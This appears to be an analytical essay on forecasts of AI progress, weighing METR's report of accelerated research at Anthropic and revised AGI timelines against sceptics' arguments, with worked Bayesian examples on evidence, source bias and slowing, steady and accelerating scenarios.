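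METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this can't be compared directly with the threefold speed-up in these forecasts because the baselines differ. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with 2024 and 2025, when the public ECI was already rising nearly twice as fast as before. Measured against the earlier rate, a further 1.9-fold increase would be a speed-up of about 3.5 times. On that reading, even the experts' 20% looks low. But index points may not track effective compute over such a long period, and one company would have to keep up the pace for two years.

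### Current expectations

The forecasts people quote today come from different dates and concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones of its own. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

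| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Institute's panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Institute's panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
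| Metaculus | 2025 | Several definitions of AGI | About 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human work. A system could take over AI research long before it could meet that standard in law or teaching.

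Different definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. Members of the AI Futures Project give a top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and such an AI would have at least the abilities that the panel's definition of AGI requires. The panel's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. They answered before METR's report, and their question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could take time. Even so, the AI Futures Project members plainly expect faster progress than the panel's experts do.

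The short-range forecasts scored so far don't show which group is closer to being right. Many of the panel's experts expect a slowdown that has not yet appeared in the data, and results have already exceeded some of their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's scenario predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred. Sarma and colleagues add that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so they can't be used to calibrate any forecaster.

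### A jump of three years

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often. In December 2025, it pushed back its model's date for full coding automation by three to five years, mainly because it had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. By April 2026, his median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

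Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted it as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

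Events with a 4% chance happen about one time in 25, so a single surprise doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong, but it is evidence against the model. Suppose the group had put a 20% chance on its model being badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the observed speed-up a 30% chance. The report would then raise the chance that the old model was badly wrong to 65%. The August forecast was probably too late and too confident, and the group had become more confident just before the miss. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. He has a point, but a company's account of its own speed is weaker evidence than an outside assessment.

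A large revision to a forecast, such as a jump of three years, can be rational even when it rests on one report. Suppose a forecaster had given a superhuman AI researcher a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and now gives it 55%. To justify that change, the new evidence would have to be 11 times as likely if the milestone arrives by then as if it doesn't. A finding could be that strong if it had a 22% chance of appearing in the first case and a 2% chance in the second, or 4% overall by the forecaster's original estimate.

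But the calculation assumes that the finding is correct. Suppose there was also a 10% chance, whether or not the milestone is near, that METR's method would give such a figure by mistake. The evidence is then only about 2.5 times as likely if the milestone is near, and the forecast should rise from 10% to 22% instead of 55%. The true speed-up could also be smaller than METR's central estimate. If the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range, and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is about 1.2-fold. That would be much less surprising under the old model.

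Lifland and colleagues used several methods for the new forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI's speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
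| The old model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual or METR overestimated it, several of the dates are too early. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI research released later in November, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in the rate at which OpenAI's own models improve. This gives some grounds for concern that the dates are too early.

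The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a model that had just failed a test, and it uses only the few simulated futures that matched the new finding. Nobody had much reason to check how the model behaved in those cases. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later. They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent, the modelling may contain errors, and they could not reach strong conclusions about why the old model had failed. Until they know why, they can't be sure the new forecasts avoid the same mistake.

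Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The filtered model's forecast can be checked soon, since it gives an even chance that a company will have such a system by the end of February.

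## Weighing the case for acceleration against the sceptics

People who expect AI progress to speed up and people who doubt it often fail to address each other's arguments, partly because the best-known sceptics make different claims. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks current methods can't reach general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks benchmarks overstate what AI can do reliably. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly however capable it becomes.

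All four could be right even if the ECI starts rising twice as fast. Naam's objection is more direct because it concerns the pace itself. He calculates that the feedback loop is far too weak for an intelligence explosion.

### Whether current methods are enough

LeCun argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and that predicting the next word doesn't teach a model to plan by imagining the results of its actions. He therefore expects human-level AI to need a different design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about superintelligence for years, says models also can't keep learning as they work. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing today's AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

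Recent mathematics is the best evidence that current methods go further than sceptics expected. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still described the claim as unverified the week after Alpöge made it. But this is little evidence that the methods work as well elsewhere, because most work has nothing like Lean to check it. The same issue of the newsletter calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

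A better reply to LeCun is that "current methods" keep changing. At the start of 2024 they didn't include reasoning models. Suppose general intelligence needs one more advance of that size and a laboratory makes it in 2028. LeCun would have been right about the models of 2026, but anyone who expected decades of delay because of his claim would have been badly wrong.

The slope of the ECI can't show whether LeCun is right, because a method can improve faster and faster and still stop short of general intelligence. Models that learned on the job or coped with unfamiliar physical situations would be much stronger evidence against him.

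### Whether reliable ability keeps up

Marcus recently disputed the claim by Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman that the singularity has arrived. In the passages The Week quotes, he complains that none of the executives has defined the term, and says "we just are not actually there yet". He also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. He doubts that any singularity will come this decade.

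The complaint about definitions is fair. The rehiring shows that some employers expected too much, but not whether the gap between test results and dependable work is growing, which is what matters for the pace of progress.

Suppose the longest tasks a model can do dependably are a tenth as long as its measured time horizon. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the model would do tasks of a given length dependably about 13 months after its measured horizon reached that length if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or 23 months after if it doubles every 7. As long as the gap stayed tenfold, both lengths would grow at the same rate. If the gap widened from tenfold to twentyfold over two years while the measured horizon doubled every 4 months, the length of tasks done dependably would double five times instead of six, or once every 4.8 months. Marcus could therefore be right that the gap exists,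 and even that it is growing, without changing the forecast pace much.

Marcus's earlier examples have also aged badly. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson describes a 2022 debate between Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander recalls that Marcus had found GPT-2 and GPT-3 unable to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and GPT-4 did. Critics can find real new failures in every model, but those that the next model fixes aren't evidence of a lasting limit. The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal research tasks supports Marcus better, because it was measured on one kind of work over time.

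### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Pinker (2026) argues in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, as quoted in Alexander's reply, that predictions of superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale running from animals through people to machines. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He returned to the dispute in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Judging by Robbins's satirical account of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Pinker still holds that intelligence is a mechanism rather than an elixir.

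*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* puts the objection in terms of measurement. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extended the line to human-level AI by 2027. Both claims assume a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence. School years put children in order, but they don't show that a child gains the same amount of intelligence each year.

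Alexander answers that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument doesn't need a more precise definition of intelligence. He adds that abilities tend to rise together, citing Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI benchmark scores. A cruise ship is also bigger than a person, even though size has many dimensions and a snake, for instance, is long but not tall. Alexander illustrates this with a 2017 joke paper that purports to prove that no machine can be larger than a person.

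Abilities that share a common factor can still be separate, however. Between the ages of 4 and 14, children's height and vocabulary rise together because both depend on age. Height predicts vocabulary quite well at those ages, but not at 18, when most people have stopped growing but are still learning words. Newer AI models likewise tend to have more computation and better data, which help with nearly everything. While that continues, a forecaster can rely on the ECI as a guide to abilities it doesn't measure. If laboratories turned to methods that improved only mathematics and programming, the index could keep rising while other abilities did not improve.

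Alexander also expects AI to eventually overtake people even at the things it does worst. This requires its weakest abilities to keep improving. An ability at a tenth of the human level would take 3.3 years to reach that level if it doubled every year.

The cruise ship example shows that one thing can be obviously bigger than another without an agreed unit of size. But a claim of acceleration needs an agreed unit, because the same models can progress steadily on one scale and accelerate on another. The objection to a single scale is therefore weak against the forecast that next year's models will be better, but stronger against the claim that the pace of progress has doubled. This is partly why METR's estimate for Anthropic varied so widely.

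Pinker's point about observation and experiment bears more directly on the pace of progress, because even a very intelligent researcher has to wait for training runs to finish. Alexander replies that nobody has a good argument for a ceiling at any particular level. His reply is sound, as the dispute over sigmoids suggests, but it doesn't address limits on how fast progress can happen.

### From capability to effects

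Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology. Inventing a method, building a product on it and getting people to use the product well are separate steps, and in their view the last usually takes longest. A hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, which takes time even if the software is excellent. Hinton's prediction about radiologists went wrong largely for this reason.

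In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who share this view prefer market indicators to capability trends. He was answering a critic who had extrapolated from METR's time horizons and the ECI to predict human-level AI soon. An advantage of markets is that people lose money when they are wrong. But market indicators also reflect adoption and profits, so they are a poor measure of how fast capability is improving. If models became twice as useful while competition halved their prices, the companies' revenue might not change.

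AI laboratories are an exception to slow adoption because they can give their engineers a better coding model as soon as it works. But slow adoption elsewhere could still hold them back by limiting their revenue. If revenue triples every year, it grows 27-fold in three years, but if it grows 50% a year, it grows only 3.4-fold. A company with the slower growth would need investors to pay for most of its new chips, and those investors might not wait as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take.

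### Combining a base rate with new reports

A forecaster who accepts some of the sceptics' points still has to estimate how likely a faster pace is. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that progress will run at twice its earlier rate for several years. That figure should come from past changes in the pace of technological progress, not from the failed predictions of human-level AI, because those were about when it would arrive.

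The next step is to weigh a report that progress has doubled. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely such a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If those chances are 60% and 10%, the report is six times as likely if the claim is true, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by six. If the claim had a 10% probability before the report, its odds rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

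A second report of the same strength multiplies the odds by six again, but only if it is independent of the first. Suppose both groups used the same test scores. If those scores misled the first group, they would probably mislead the second too. The second group might then report a doubling 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it isn't, so its report counts only 1.5 times. The two calculations are

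$$\tfrac{1}{9}\times 6\times 6=4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{9}\times 6\times 1.5=1,$$

which mean 80% and 50%. The result also depends on the starting figure:

| Starting chance | After one report | After two independent reports | If the second largely repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 65% | 32% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 69% |

These numbers are illustrative. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, dismisses numerical odds of human extinction as "moods with decimal points", and the same criticism would apply to the 10% here if it were offered as a measurement. The arithmetic is useful because it shows which judgements the answer depends on. One of the most important is the chance that such a report would appear by mistake. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% halves the strength of each report as evidence, so two independent reports give 50% instead of 80%.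 Raising the chance of a correct report from 60% to 70% makes much less difference.

Much of the evidence for acceleration overlaps. The AI Futures Project's November forecast used METR's finding at Anthropic as an input, so anyone who counts both counts the finding twice. News coverage can also make one event look like several. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, several outlets presented it as a new alarm. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that such warnings had been around for years.

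OpenAI's finding that its own models have improved only slightly faster than before is more independent, and it is evidence against the field's pace having doubled. If the finding is twice as likely when the pace of the whole field hasn't doubled as when it has, it lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to 33%. It has little bearing on whether Anthropic's pace has doubled, so the forecaster has to say first whose progress the claim is about.

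### Slowing, steady and accelerating cases

A chance of acceleration isn't yet a forecast of capability, because the forecaster also needs to say what happens otherwise. Suppose one report has raised the chance of a doubled pace to 40%, and the forecaster gives 35% to a steady pace and 25% to half the present pace. If the time horizon now doubles every six months, the three cases lead to very different results:

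| Case | Chance | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time to grow 64-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 25% | 12 months | 4-fold | 6 years |
| Steady | 35% | 6 months | 16-fold | 3 years |
| Accelerating | 40% | 3 months | 256-fold | 1.5 years |

The most likely growth over two years is 256-fold, because acceleration is the most probable of the three cases. The median is 16-fold, because there is a 75% chance that growth is at least that large and a 60% chance that it is no larger. The mean is 109-fold, which isn't close to the growth in any of the three cases, and the accelerating case contributes 94% of it. Averaging the number of doublings instead gives 5.1, or about 34-fold growth, so "the average forecast" could mean either 109-fold or 34-fold.

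The most likely time to 64-fold growth is 1.5 years, the median is 3 years and the mean is about 3.2. If the slowing case included some chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean would be infinite, which is one reason surveys report medians. The gap between the most likely and median dates also matters in the public debate. Pinker acknowledged this gap in the forecasts behind *AI 2027* when he pointed out in November that 2027 was about six weeks away.

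Which of these summaries to use depends on the purpose. The median suits a bet at even odds, but a government preparing for dangerous capabilities needs to look at the accelerating case itself, which the median does not show.

Giving each of the three cases a single doubling time also exaggerates how suddenly the forecast should change. If the chance of acceleration rose from 40% to 51%, the median growth would jump from 16-fold to 256-fold. A real forecast would give each case a range of doubling times, so the cases would overlap and the median would move gradually.

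People tend to make such ranges too narrow. *Overconfident Pessimism* cites research in which people gave ranges they felt 80% sure of, but the ranges contained the truth only 30% to 40% of the time. When people estimated the low and high ends in separate steps, which made them think of different reasons for each, the figure rose to nearly 60%. A forecaster could do the same by writing down why progress might slow, and then why it might accelerate.

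The essay mainly criticises scientists who call the future unpredictable and then say confidently that a technology is more than fifty years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. One such mistake doesn't show that pessimistic forecasts are usually wrong, but not knowing how hard a technology is to build is no reason to extend the range of possible dates only at the late end.

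### Interests, selection and silence

AI companies raise money on the expectation of fast progress, and people who expect it are more likely to join them. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that "superintelligence is arriving", a product his own company hopes to build. According to Prospect, journalists treat people in the industry as the natural experts and ignore outside critics or, in the linguist Emily Bender's words, put them in a "sceptics box".

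Critics are a selected group too. A writer who has built a readership on doubt risks losing some of it by changing sides, and reporters who want a sceptical quotation can go to known sceptics. But people and companies don't always support the view that seems to serve their interests. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. Mechanize, an AI company that was advertising for engineers, sponsored Hanania's sceptical post. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) mentions reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic might have included the warning because it believed it, wanted protection from lawsuits, or wanted its technology to sound powerful.

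Distrust of a source should reduce the weight given to its report. The earlier report appears 60% of the time if the pace has doubled and 10% of the time if it hasn't. If there is a 50% chance that its source would announce a doubling whatever the facts, those figures rise to 80% and 55%. The report then multiplies the odds of a doubling by only 1.45 instead of six, and raises a 10% chance to 14% instead of 40%. If the source would always announce a doubling, the announcement is equally likely either way and the chance stays at 10%.

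In this calculation, the chance of a doubling never falls below 10%, however biased the source is. The announcement would count against a doubling only if the source were more likely to make it when progress had not doubled. That could happen if a company boasted mainly to reassure investors after a bad year, but a critic would need evidence of that pattern beyond the company's financial interest. Likewise, if a sceptic always denies that progress is fast, we learn very little from another denial, and it isn't evidence of fast progress.

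Silence can be informative when a source had a strong reason to speak. Suppose a company would publicise a doubling 95% of the time when it had one, and would claim one 70% of the time when it hadn't. It would stay silent 5% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, so silence is six times as likely when there was no doubling. Silence isn't informative in this way if the company would have withheld the evidence whatever it showed. Anthropic's commercial reasons for cutting METR's report applied whether the details pointed to fast or slow progress, so the cuts aren't evidence of either, though they do justify allowing a higher chance of error in the published finding.

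Statements that go against a source's usual position deserve more weight, because bias doesn't easily explain them. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. His admission is better evidence of fast progress than the same remark from Altman would be, but it concerns the past and isn't a forecast for next year.

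Pinker also suggested in his open letter that bets should be on verifiable predictions rather than on who persuades an audience. The two sides could bet on the ECI, whose top score should rise by about 14 points in a year at the present rate and by 28 at twice that rate. They might bet at even odds on whether the rise exceeds 21. The bet would not test the claims of LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Pinker could win or lose it without changing his mind about intelligence.
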